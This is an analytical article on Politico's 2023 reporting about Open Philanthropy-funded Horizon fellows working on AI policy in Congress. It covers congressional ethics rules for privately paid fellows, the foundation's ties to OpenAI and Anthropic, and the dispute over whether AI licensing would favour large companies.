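# Press investigations of philanthropy-funded AI staffers in the US Congress

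## How outside money came to pay for staff in Congress

In October 2023 the news site Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about the dangers of artificial intelligence, was paying through a nonprofit for staff who worked on AI policy in the US Congress. Later reports covered AI companies that had helped pay for a second group of such staff, and the movement to which the foundation had close ties. This coverage led to the accusation that private donors had captured American AI policy, an accusation that journalists and politicians have since repeated and disputed.

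Outside-funded fellowships in Congress are much older than the AI boom. The fellows work in a congressional office for a fixed term while another organisation pays their salaries. Universities, scientific societies, think tanks and industry groups send such fellows every year. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, a 2018 review by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that one alumni directory goes back to 1973. POGO, a Washington watchdog, has itself sent fellows to Congress.

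### What a fellow does, and for whom

A fellow may work in a member's personal office or for a committee. Staff in a personal office deal with constituents, advise the senator or representative on votes and draft the member's bills, and one aide may have to cover several unrelated subjects. A technical specialist there can easily be the only person who knows the subject. A committee covers a particular field, and it holds hearings and revises bills before they reach the floor. Its staff work for the chair or for the senior member of the minority party, and a specialist who joins them works with aides who follow the field full time.

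In both places fellows do real staff work. Politico, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, quoted an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues" among the fellows' tasks. POGO described an older case, from 2016, in which the American Nuclear Society was paying $60,000 to a fellow who worked for the Senate energy committee on a large energy bill with nuclear provisions. When the bill passed the Senate, Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked him by name along with the regular staff, and he later took a job with the committee. POGO thought this looked like a conflict of interest. The society replied that it kept its fellows at arm's length.

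Fellows take day-to-day instructions from senior aides or a committee's policy staff, but formal responsibility lies higher up. In the Senate, the supervising senator must decide whether a fellowship is proper.

### Why Congress was short of technical staff

Congress once had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote technical studies for committees. Congress cut off its funding in 1995, and the office closed.

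Staff numbers fell as well, mostly in the House. POGO cites figures from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, showing that House offices lost 3,040 staffers between 1979 and 2015, while the Senate lost 35. Shrinking staffs are often given as the reason Congress relies on fellows, which is plausible for the House. In the Senate, where the offices at the centre of the Politico story were, the problem would instead be that staffing barely changed while the population and the range of technical subjects grew.

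Tim Stretton, in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, told a House committee that high turnover meant offices could lose even their knowledge of the ethics rules on fellows. He said fellows appeal to understaffed offices because they bring expertise and the office does not have to fund their salaries. Stretton wanted Congress to spend more on its own staff so that it would depend less on outsiders.

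Low pay and slow recruitment also keep specialists out of government, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a Founders Pledge profile for donors that puts the share of AI PhD graduates who enter government below 1 percent. Founders Pledge was recommending a gift to Horizon, so it had an interest in emphasizing the shortage. But Politico found that both supporters and opponents of the foundation's influence attributed the growth of its network largely to Washington's lack of staff who understood technology.

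### Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and Horizon

Most of the money Open Philanthropy gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later ran the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

The foundation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Some of its adherents give priority to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, and count advanced AI among the most likely causes. Politico reported that by 2023 the movement had followers in senior positions at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had made the movement famous but had by then become an embarrassment to it. Many AI researchers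 considered the existential risk from AI speculative and wanted Congress to deal first with bias, misinformation and other harms from systems already in use.

The foundation's money reached Congress through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, took a doctorate in political science, worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI and then helped to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that while recruiting for the think tank he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. He said that hiring them was risky and that he knew of few programmes that could prepare them.

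Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship. Zwetsloot had no legal entity for it in 2022, so the foundation housed the project until Horizon could operate on its own, and provided almost $3 million for the first class. Politico wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon, while Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently from the beginning. Both accounts can be true. Nobody disputes that the foundation provided the start-up money and the legal entity. Open Philanthropy and Horizon say the foundation also stayed out of choosing and placing fellows, but the only evidence for this is their word.

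Zwetsloot told the podcaster Jordan Schneider, in *Doing Big Things in Policy*, that Horizon looks for fellows with ambition and a motive of public service, and that it takes lawyers as well as people with doctorates in machine learning. He has also said that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. But Politico found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, which stated that the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also stated that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's own page on the fellowship no longer carried that language.

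Successful applicants then get about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policy is made and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks that might host them. If a fellow and a host agree on a match, Horizon pays for a placement of one or two years, and the fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress. In late 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000 plus a stipend for health insurance, and junior fellows, mainly recent graduates, got $70,000. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he kept pay near government levels because he wanted people who would stay in public service afterwards. He said that the fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on, and that Horizon turns down donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

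Horizon did not invent any of this. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) also placed technical fellows in Congress.

### The legal basis

Politico reported that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows on Capitol Hill or in the federal government. The act covers fellows at federal agencies but not those who work for members of Congress or congressional committees.

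The Act lets the head of a federal agency borrow an employee of a state or local government, a university or an "other organization" for up to two years, and extend the loan by up to two more. A nonprofit can count as an "other organization" if one of its principal functions is to offer professional advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Horizon could plausibly qualify, and the Act plainly covers the Department of Defense and the State Department, where some of its fellows work.

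Whether the law covers congressional offices depends on its definition of "Federal agency", in section 3371 of *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, the U.S. Government Publishing Office's official text of that part of the US Code. The definition includes executive agencies, military departments and the federal courts. In the legislative branch, it includes the Library of Congress, the Botanic Garden, the Government Publishing Office, the Congressional Budget Office, the Office of the Architect of the Capitol and the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed decades ago. It does not list the offices of senators or representatives, or congressional committees.

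The Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch to the Act's list. Its regulation, in the online Code of Federal Regulations, repeats the statutory list and adds no congressional office. A senator's office would be an odd addition, since the legislative bodies on the list are support agencies, not the offices of elected members. Unless the agency has made a determination that appears in neither the Act nor the regulation, the Act does not cover a fellow who works for a senator.

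Senate Rule 38 forbids private subsidies, in cash or in kind, for official Senate work, which on its face would rule out a privately paid aide. But in its guidance on the rule, *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, the Senate Ethics Committee makes an exception for fellowships that are primarily of educational benefit to the fellow and not a means of doing the office's core work. The supervising senator decides whether a fellowship meets that standard. In a short guide for office administrators, the Senate Ethics Committee (2021) gave a foundation as an example of an acceptable sponsor.

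Under Rule 41, as printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, a fellow who works full time for more than 90 days in a calendar year must agree in writing to follow the Senate Code of Official Conduct as an employee would. If a fellow serves for more than four weeks while paid by anyone other than the US government, the supervisor must report who pays and how much when the service begins, at the end of each calendar quarter, and when the service ends. Under the rule, these reports go to the Select Committee on Ethics, but in practice offices follow the committee's guidance and file them with the Senate's Office of Public Records, where the public can inspect them. Highly paid fellows must also disclose their personal finances, but the threshold was already $132,552 in 2021, well above Horizon's usual salary.

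Politico's sentence was accurate for the executive branch but, on the texts of the statute and the regulation, wrong for Capitol Hill. Its practical conclusion was right, since a nonprofit may lawfully pay a Senate fellow. The mistake still matters because the Senate's permission comes with a condition that directly affects a fellow who writes AI policy. Someone whose pay comes primarily from a "single company, individual, or industry" may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. A 2013 version of the guidance, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition on Unofficial Office Accounts*, contained the same restriction. Politico quoted Stretton as saying that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, but a version of that rule was already Senate policy.

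It is much less clear how far the bar extends. Horizon's defenders can point out that the fellow's pay comes from a nonprofit with several donors, but critics can trace most of the early money to one foundation and, through it, to one couple. The current guidance also has a broader rule, absent in 2013, that a fellow may not work on the interests of any "outside entity" that funds the programme. It is uncertain whether the committee had added this rule by October 2023. Neither version defines "interest". A nuclear trade group that stands to gain from a nuclear bill clearly has one, but it is harder to say whether a foundation does if it wants Congress to take catastrophic risk seriously and says it seeks no profit from that. If the foundation's policy aims count as an interest, an AI specialist paid with its money could hardly work on AI at all. Stretton had answered that objection in his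 testimony by saying that fellowships exist to educate the fellow, not to provide free labour. His answer is faithful to the rules, but it is difficult to square with the fact that some offices take fellows precisely because those offices lack expertise.

Enforcement was weak long before anyone asked about AI. POGO examined 442 Senate fellowship reports from April 2016 to July 2018 and found that about 14 percent did not name the source of the money. It also checked 230 Senate placements from 2008 to 2018 in the AAAS directory and could find both required forms for only 30 percent. The forms were on paper, and anyone who wanted to read them had to visit an office. The Senate also did not require sponsors to disclose their own funders. Four fellows from an Asian Pacific American institute correctly reported the institute as their source of pay, but the forms did not name the institute's own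 sponsors, which included Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute. Likewise, a Horizon fellow's form could truthfully name Horizon as the payer and omit Open Philanthropy.

The House has a similar ban and a similar exception, with almost no disclosure. It banned private support in 1977, after a commission concluded that neither private corporations nor anyone else should pay for the House's official business. Educational fellowships are exempt if they give no undue advantage to special interests, according to a 1990 letter reprinted in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual 2022 Edition* (2022). Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for the programmes that send them.

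The manual defines a fellow narrowly, as someone in an established mid-career education programme who keeps drawing their usual pay from an employer. That fits an engineer on loan from her company better than a recent graduate on a Horizon salary, although the manual includes an example of an acceptable "visiting fellow" who lives on a programme's stipend. Fellows may not take on duties that bring any "direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor. In another example, the House Ethics Committee allows a drug company's scientist to join the Science Committee on company pay as long as she avoids legislation that would directly benefit the company. The Ethics Committee also concedes that House rules technically cannot be enforced against people who are not House employees. As Stretton complained, the House kept no records on fellows, so outsiders could not find out how many there were or who paid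 them.

### Congress and AI in autumn 2023

These rules had drawn little attention when Congress began serious work on AI. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, opened a series of AI Insight Forums, where senators met technology executives and researchers behind closed doors. His main partners on AI legislation were Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, both Republicans.

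Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, were working on their own framework, which would require companies to get a government license to develop advanced AI. Industry leaders disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in June that it "looks like picking winners".

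The framework was still an outline, and at that stage an aide who understands the technology can have a lot of influence over the wording. Politico reported that by October, Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal each had a Horizon fellow in his office.

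## October 2023: Politico's report on the fellows and the answers of their offices

Politico published Brendan Bordelon's article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, on 13 October 2023, a month after Schumer's first forum. Most of his findings were about who worked where and who paid them, which is easier to check than the headline's claim about power. He drew on documents, interviews, Horizon's website and photographs, which differ a good deal in what they can prove.

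The documents provide the strongest evidence on funding. Open Philanthropy's published grant record lists $2,869,940 for the first class of 15 fellows, along with each fellow's name and host. Some of that money went to host organisations and programme running costs rather than salaries. According to its recruitment page for that class, which had a September 2021 deadline, the foundation would pay some fellows directly through scholarship grants and others through a think tank or partner organisation. So it was literally true that Open Philanthropy funded the first class of fellows.

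Funding for the second class, which started in 2023, is a little harder to trace. By then Horizon was an independent nonprofit with several donors, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation among them. The Chronicle also reported that Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first independent year. Zwetsloot acknowledged that launch grants from Open Philanthropy had given Horizon some runway, so Politico was right about the main original source of the money, but these figures are not enough to match a particular 2023 salary to a particular donor.

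Horizon's website is good evidence of where fellows worked, because Horizon had no obvious reason to invent a placement and a Senate office could easily have contradicted a false claim. It is much weaker evidence of what the fellows did there, and Politico depended mostly on the offices for that information.

### The placements, office by office

Martin Heinrich's office had taken a fellow from the first class. Open Philanthropy's biographies of that class describe him as a computational astrophysicist who had worked for the chipmaker Nvidia, where he helped the Department of Energy use its supercomputers. In the Senate he was to support Heinrich's technology and energy portfolio and the bipartisan Senate AI Caucus, which Heinrich co-chaired. The placement began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and about a year before Schumer's forums, so nobody could have arranged it with the 2023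 licensing fight in mind, although an aide who arrives early is well placed when serious drafting starts. Placements lasted 12 months and could run for a second term, so the fellow whom Politico reported there in October 2023 may have been the same man on an extension or a successor.

Mike Rounds's office did not reply to Politico. A staff profile from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, describes a former AI fellow who supported Rounds's office on AI, technology and security. The profile describes real AI work but omits who paid for it, so it can't confirm that this was the Horizon placement. Rounds also had permanent staff working on AI. In July 2023, Axios (2023) listed his national security adviser among Republican AI staffers to watch.

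Todd Young's office gave a more useful answer, saying that its Horizon fellow worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". The office had an interest in saying this, but the Axios list, published three months before the criticism, supports it. Axios named Young's legislative director and a legislative assistant as the people who would lead his work on AI, and did not describe a Horizon fellow in that role. It also mentioned a mathematician on an AAAS fellowship who was helping Young research policy options and draft legislation, so the office apparently did use an outside fellow for AI drafting, though not one from Horizon. The office's answer leaves open what work on AI its Horizon fellow did do.

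The placement in Richard Blumenthal's office looks the most awkward. The fellow had come from OpenAI, and Blumenthal was writing a framework with a licensing requirement that OpenAI's chief executive had publicly urged Congress to adopt. Blumenthal's office would not tell Politico whether the fellow worked on licensing.

That refusal doesn't establish much. Senate offices routinely decline to discuss which aide handles which provision, and Altman had argued for licensing to senators in person, so Blumenthal did not need a fellow to bring him the idea. But the question was reasonable, and the office could have answered it in one sentence. Zwetsloot later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that having worked for a large AI company did not make a fellow a supporter of it, and that some former employees were quite critical because of what they had seen there. That is surely true of some of them,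 but it doesn't show what this fellow thought or did.

In the House, Politico reported a placement on the Science Committee, which handles research and technical standards. Outside fellows working on AI were not unusual there. TechCongress' *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) describes a technologist who had joined the majority staff of the committee's research and technology subcommittee, and whose subjects included AI research and standards. A Horizon fellow on the committee would have been one of several people who knew the technology, some of them permanent staff and some outside fellows, whereas a fellow in a senator's personal office may be the only one.

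The last placement was on the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee said that the fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories and authorises money for research, and that it had then hired the fellow. Open Philanthropy's list for 2022 has one person with the committee, on its Subcommittee on Space and Science, who is presumably the same fellow. That person had earlier helped start-ups sell to the federal government and worked as a paralegal at the Federal Trade Commission.

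The CHIPS and Science Act matters to AI because advanced AI runs on advanced chips, but it does not regulate AI or license developers. The timing is also a little odd, because President Biden signed the act in August 2022 and, according to the foundation's biographies, the fellows started "this summer". Congressional fellows were originally scheduled to start in February, which would have left time to work on the bill itself. If the fellow started in the summer, most of the work must have come in the last weeks before passage or afterwards, when the committee was overseeing how agencies carried out the law.

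The hiring met Horizon's goal of moving people into permanent public service. Once the Senate pays the salary, the worry about outside funding mostly goes away too. A critic could correctly reply that the foundation had paid for the trial period of a permanent member of the committee's staff, though the same is true of any successful fellowship.

### Counting the fellows

Politico reported "more than a dozen" fellows across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Six of them, fewer than half, worked in Congress, with four in senators' offices and two on committees.

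Six is also a generous count, because the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow. Horizon was therefore still paying at most five people in Congress in October 2023. One of them, Young's fellow, worked on biosecurity, so at most four could have worked mainly on AI. Two of those four worked for Rounds and Blumenthal, whose offices did not describe the fellows' work.

Fortune (2023), which repeated Politico's findings four days later, wrote of more than a dozen "AI fellows" in Congress, agencies and think tanks, but only ten of the 15 fellows in the first class worked on AI. The other five worked on biosecurity. One of them went to the Department of Health and Human Services, and Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a Horizon fellow there had helped run the programme that provided free home COVID tests and masks.

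Ten of the first class went to think tanks, including the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, three went to federal agencies, and only two went to Congress. The fellows' presence in Congress had clearly grown by October 2023, but it was still small compared with that of the established programmes. TechCongress alone expected to place 24 technologists there during 2023, though they covered cybersecurity and other subjects as well as AI. According to Open Philanthropy's recruitment page, about 100 congressional offices were interested in 30 AAAS fellows in 2019.

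Head counts can also understate the fellows' potential influence. Congress has 100 senators and 435 voting House members, but nearly all of them had little to do with AI bills in 2023. Horizon's four Senate placements were in the offices of Schumer's three main partners and of one of the two senators behind the licensing framework. It would be hard to pick four better offices for influencing AI legislation. This is the strongest part of Bordelon's reporting, because the pattern is real and very few voters, or even senators, would have known about it.

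The fellows' concentration in these offices could have come from ordinary matching. A fellow who has spent years on machine learning will want to work for a senator who is writing AI bills, and that senator has more use for the fellow than a colleague on the Agriculture Committee does. TechCongress and AAAS fellows with the same training would tend to join the same offices, and the mathematician in Young's office is an example. The concentration isn't evidence of intent, but it did put people paid by one funder close to the drafting.

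Politico's headline phrase "took over Washington" goes well beyond this. The headline refers to a network of advisers, and the article also covered think tanks and federal agencies, but taking over Washington would mean controlling its decisions, which a count of placements can't establish. Five fellows who answer to senior aides, in offices with permanent staff assigned to the same subject, are a foothold. The article still describes a foundation that had helped put people in several of the offices that mattered most for AI, which seems important enough without the exaggeration.

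### Presence, participation and influence

Whether the fellows shaped legislation involves three questions. The first is whether a fellow was present, meaning that he or she worked in the office or attended a meeting. The second is whether the fellow participated by doing some of the work on a bill, such as research, drafting or negotiation. The third is whether the fellow had influence, meaning that the bill or the senator's position came out differently because of the fellow. Each is harder to prove than the one before, and proving presence does not establish influence.

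The fellows' presence in congressional offices is not in doubt. As evidence of their participation, Politico pointed to an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among their tasks. The foundation published this recruitment page in 2021, before it had selected any fellows, to tell applicants what a job in Congress might involve. The page also lists research, preparing for meetings and hearings, and building coalitions, and almost any fellowship programme on Capitol Hill could have written the same list.

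A job description is still some evidence of what a fellow worked on. If fellows are supposed to help with legislation, it would be surprising if a fellow with AI expertise had no involvement in the AI legislation his senator was writing. The biography of Heinrich's fellow is better evidence than the general list because it links him to the office's technology portfolio and the AI Caucus, which makes it very likely that he took part in Heinrich's AI work. However, it does not name a bill, and it dates from the start of the placement, so it too describes what he was going to do.

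Politico also cited photographs of two Horizon fellows at the AI Insight Forum in September. Attending the closed session was a privilege, and a fellow could have learned a lot about what senators and company chiefs were thinking. But the photographs can't show whether the fellows advised anyone or just took notes. Aides from the offices that organised the forum had an ordinary reason to attend. The Office of Senator Mike Rounds (2023) said in its newsletter that Rounds moderated the session with Schumer, and a senator moderating a forum on AI will want his technology staff nearby.

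*Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work* gives direct evidence of participation by a fellow from a different program. In it, Kiri Wagstaff describes her year as an AAAS fellow with Senator Mark Kelly in 2023 and 2024. She says she worked with a team to research, draft and build support for the Consumers LEARN AI Act, a bill to improve what consumers know about AI. This is her own account and could overstate her role, but it identifies a person, a bill and specific tasks. The Axios report on Young's mathematician is also direct evidence, though less specific. Politico's recruitment page and photographs don't provide such evidence for any Horizon fellow.

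Even Wagstaff's account doesn't show that the fellow had influence. She credits a team, and her account doesn't make clear which provisions would have been missing if somebody else had held the fellowship. To show influence on the licensing framework, for instance, a reporter would need drafts from before and after the fellow's advice, or an aide willing to say that the fellow changed the senator's mind. A match between the text and the fellow's views would not be enough, because Altman and others were arguing for licensing in public, and a senator might have arrived at the same text without the fellow's advice.

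The October article showed that fellows worked in congressional offices and gave good grounds to think some took part in AI work, but it did not show that any of them had influenced a bill. It would be unfair to blame Bordelon for this, because congressional drafting is private, junior aides rarely speak on the record, and the offices that could have settled the matter either ignored him or would not answer. The lack of proof partly reflects this secrecy, so one or more fellows may still have had a large effect.

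Fortune dropped some of this caution when it picked up the story, writing that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy" and that the foundation was "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" is especially hard to defend for the first class, since Open Philanthropy had posted the fellows' names, employers and biographies on its website in 2022. But few people outside the field had read them, and a constituent who rang a Senate office in 2023 would not have known that one of the aides had a private sponsor. Politico did a service by making this obscure arrangement better known.

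### How the fellows were chosen

The remaining dispute was about how fellows were selected and placed. A donor that picks fellows who already agree with it doesn't need to give them instructions. Horizon's critics worried that the programme selected people who believed in catastrophic risk from AI and then steered them into useful offices. Zwetsloot denied that it did either.

Politico's main evidence about the fellows' beliefs was the August 2022 document, which had a line about considering candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks. Taken alone, the line is fairly mild, because considering such people doesn't mean requiring everyone to share their outlook. The passage on ideological diversity also suggested there was no such requirement. A programme that covers biosecurity is also bound to attract people who worry about pandemics.

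Other recruiting language from the period was stronger. The programme told applicants for its first two classes that it would look for sufficient alignment with the foundation's priorities, which it described in the first year as longtermist, meaning they gave great weight to the far future. The public recruitment page was for people with an interest in, experience with or expertise on the "long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and related technologies, and applicants had to write a statement of motivation. These requirements suggest that an applicant's outlook mattered. Someone who knew a lot about machine learning but thought talk of catastrophe was silly could have applied, and might have got in, but the criteria did not favour them.

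Horizon later removed the wording, but every Horizon fellow in Congress in October 2023 had applied under it. Applications for the second class closed in mid-September 2022, within weeks of the document's last update, and the third class was not due to start until 2024. Horizon may have dropped the wording because its policy changed after it left the foundation, or because it realized the old text would look bad in the press. Zwetsloot's statement that Horizon does not screen for belief in long-term AI risk may well describe its practice in late 2023, but it needs more qualification than he gave it as an account of how the first two classes came about.

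The fellows the programme selected look more mixed than its criteria suggest. Of the 15 biographies for 2022, three mention earlier work at research groups known for their interest in existential or long-term risk: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Another fellow had worked on AI bias at the Census Bureau and organised for Data for Black Lives, and another had studied algorithmic fairness and went to a project on equity in public technology. Both had worked on the present-day harms that critics said the foundation's network was pushing aside. Neither of the two fellows who went to Congress that year lists any of the three risk groups. The biographies are only weak evidence against the critics, because someone can believe strongly in AI catastrophe without having worked for an institute that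 studies it, but this mix would be surprising if the programme had taken only believers.

The fellows' assignments were varied too. The examples Zwetsloot gave The Chronicle of Philanthropy included audits of AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. He chose the examples himself, so they are probably not a random sample. He also said that Horizon takes no policy positions and doesn't teach any to its fellows.

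The evidence for steering is weaker. Under the 2021 rules, finalists had to find a host that would accept them, and those who failed left the programme. Congressional fellows had three weeks of full-time training in Washington, then three weeks to interview with offices and choose one. According to the page, TechCongress fellows had received seven offers each in 2020. If Horizon's fellows were anywhere near as popular, they had several offices to choose from. The foundation's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placement, according to The New American, a conservative magazine that retold Politico's story.

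This is probably right about who made the final choice, but the programme's staff could still influence it. They promised to hold one-on-one conversations to identify suitable hosts, coach finalists for interviews and introduce them to hiring managers once they had a shortlist. A fellow new to Washington would rely heavily on that advice. It would be natural for the staff to suggest the senators most active on AI, whom a fellow would want anyway for the same reasons.

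Under the original terms, a fellow who wanted a second term needed the agreement of both the host and Open Philanthropy, which also fits poorly with the picture of a funder that stayed out of placements. The foundation may have left this decision to Zwetsloot's team, which ran the programme under its name, and there is no sign that it ever refused an extension because of a fellow's views or work. Still, under the published terms, a fellow in a Senate office who hoped to stay another year had a reason to care what the foundation thought.

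## October 2023: the charge of conflict of interest and the funders' defence

Critics thought the foundation had something to gain from Congress and a strong view of what Congress should do, which would make its opinion of the fellows matter. The subheading of *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* raised both concerns, describing the network as "potentially boxing out other worries and benefiting top AI companies" that had ties to it.

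Industry capture and donor capture are separate accusations. In industry capture, policy bends to serve the companies it should regulate. For that to happen here, the foundation or its friends would have to want OpenAI or Anthropic to prosper, and the fellows would have to help. In donor capture, policy bends towards a private funder's priorities, so a donor with no financial stake could still be guilty of it. The article also accused Open Philanthropy of using Horizon to hide where the fellows' pay came from, which a funder could do with good motives or bad ones.

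### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

The oldest tie Politico listed dates from 2016, when Sam Altman led a $50 million venture-capital investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. The deal suggests that the two men were on good terms, but it gave Moskovitz no share of OpenAI's profits, because the money went into his own company. Asana and OpenAI also shared a director, Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

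In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, said the grant was "to support work on AI safety, not an equity investment", which is right, since OpenAI was then a pure nonprofit with no shares to sell. But the grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy at the time. He held the seat until 2021.

The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021, although Politico did not report how much of it was his. Luke Muehlhauser, the foundation's senior program officer for AI governance and policy, sat on Anthropic's four-seat board. Karnofsky, by 2023 the foundation's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had been a roommate of her brother Dario, the chief executive.

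Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from Anthropic "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". Even if he had supplied the whole $124 million himself, it would have been less than 1 percent of his fortune, which Politico put at nearly $19 billion, so greed is a poor explanation for what he did. But the pledge doesn't remove the interest altogether, because if Anthropic did well, the couple's philanthropy would have more to spend, including on AI policy.

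Levine said that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic, which addresses whether he stood to profit personally. But a director owes duties to the company whether or not he owns shares, and Muehlhauser's other job was to oversee the foundation's work on the policies that would regulate Anthropic.

The article included no specific response about Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, only Levine's general statement that it was "misguided" to think that the foundation, its funders or its grantees had financial motives. Founders usually own a good deal of their company, and federal conflict-of-interest law treats a spouse's financial interests as an official's own. The law did not apply to Karnofsky, who was not an official, but the reasoning behind it fits his case, and this tie is the hardest in the article to dismiss.

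Horizon also had a tie to OpenAI. Its 2022 tax return, republished by the charity database Civic Intelligence, lists three board members: Zwetsloot, his co-founder Joan Gass, and Helen Toner, who was also a director of OpenAI. In November 2023, five weeks after Politico's article, Toner and D'Angelo were among the four directors who dismissed Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, though he returned within days. Their vote makes it hard to argue that people who sat on both sides simply did the company's bidding. It has no bearing on Anthropic, where the foundation's ties were stronger.

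These ties could affect a bill only if they changed what a fellow did. Politico had no evidence that Moskovitz, Muehlhauser or Karnofsky had ever told a fellow what to do. Zwetsloot said the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He argued that expertise inside government protected against the industry, because offices without it risk "being overpowered", in effect by corporate lobbyists. But the critics did not need to prove that anyone had instructed a fellow if the policy the foundation's network favoured also suited the companies.

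### Who would gain from licensing

The critics had licensing in mind. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only "a subset of companies" could accommodate a licensing regime, so it would entrench existing monopolies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, also thought that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would favour the companies that already led the field.

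Their argument depends on fixed costs. A company that wanted a licence would have to pay for lawyers, security and testing, and wait while officials considered its application. Much of this would cost a small applicant about as much as a large one. If a licence cost $5 million, for example, the expense would be minor for OpenAI, but a start-up with $10 million would spend half its money before training anything. These figures are illustrative, as neither critic gave an estimate in the article.

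Levine argued the opposite, saying rules for frontier models, the most powerful ones at a given time, would place "unique hurdles and costs" on companies that already had vast resources. He said this would give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, because the rules would not cover the less dangerous systems they build.

Raji and Levine were talking about different rules. Raji assumed the start-up would have to apply for a licence, while Levine assumed it would be exempt, because the government would set the threshold well above anything a start-up builds. If Levine is right about the threshold, the start-up with $10 million pays nothing and the fixed-cost argument fails for that company. But the exemption is worth much less to a company that wants to catch up with OpenAI, because it would end once the company's models became good enough to compete. The company would then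 face costs that OpenAI had paid long before. Licensing could therefore be harmless to a small firm that makes scheduling software for dentists and still protect OpenAI from a serious rival.

Levine's argument also requires the threshold to stay high. As computing power gets cheaper, a threshold set at a fixed amount of computing would cover smaller and smaller companies unless somebody kept raising it.

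Blumenthal and Hawley's outline covered sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which only a few rich companies could build in 2023. It also covered AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, which much smaller companies sell, so it didn't match either picture. Levine's exemption would not have helped a small facial-recognition company. The outline also had too little detail for anyone to work out what a licence would cost. Politico wrote that "many AI experts" disputed Levine's claim, but it quoted only Raji and Venkatasubramanian on the point.

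The companies' positions fit poorly with the charge of industry capture. Altman, who wanted licensing, ran OpenAI, in which the foundation had no equity. Moskovitz's money was in Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing in a public post. Licensing was therefore a strange policy to choose if the aim was to profit from the Anthropic investment. Clark's post may not have been the company's settled view, since Anthropic's spokespeople would not comment on the record about its ties to the foundation or its goals in Washington. A company can also profit from a rule that it argued against. Still, critics who saw licensing as a favour to both companies needed to explain why an Anthropic co-founder opposed it.

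The best evidence that people in the foundation's network were pressing Congress for licensing involved a scientist at RAND, a think tank, rather than a Horizon fellow. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, whom Politico described as a well-known effective altruist, emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations established by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He attached a detailed licensing proposal, which he said he had shared with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties". He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and its attribution off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email's contents and said Alstott had asked for secrecy because the proposal was not yet final.

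RAND's confirmation makes this solid evidence of private advocacy, although the figure of 40 is Alstott's own. It is much weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy was behind the advocacy. The foundation gave RAND $5.5 million in the same month to study risks from advanced AI, but the timing doesn't show that the grant paid for the proposal, and RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis. Politico also did not report whether any of the 40 staffers was a Horizon fellow.

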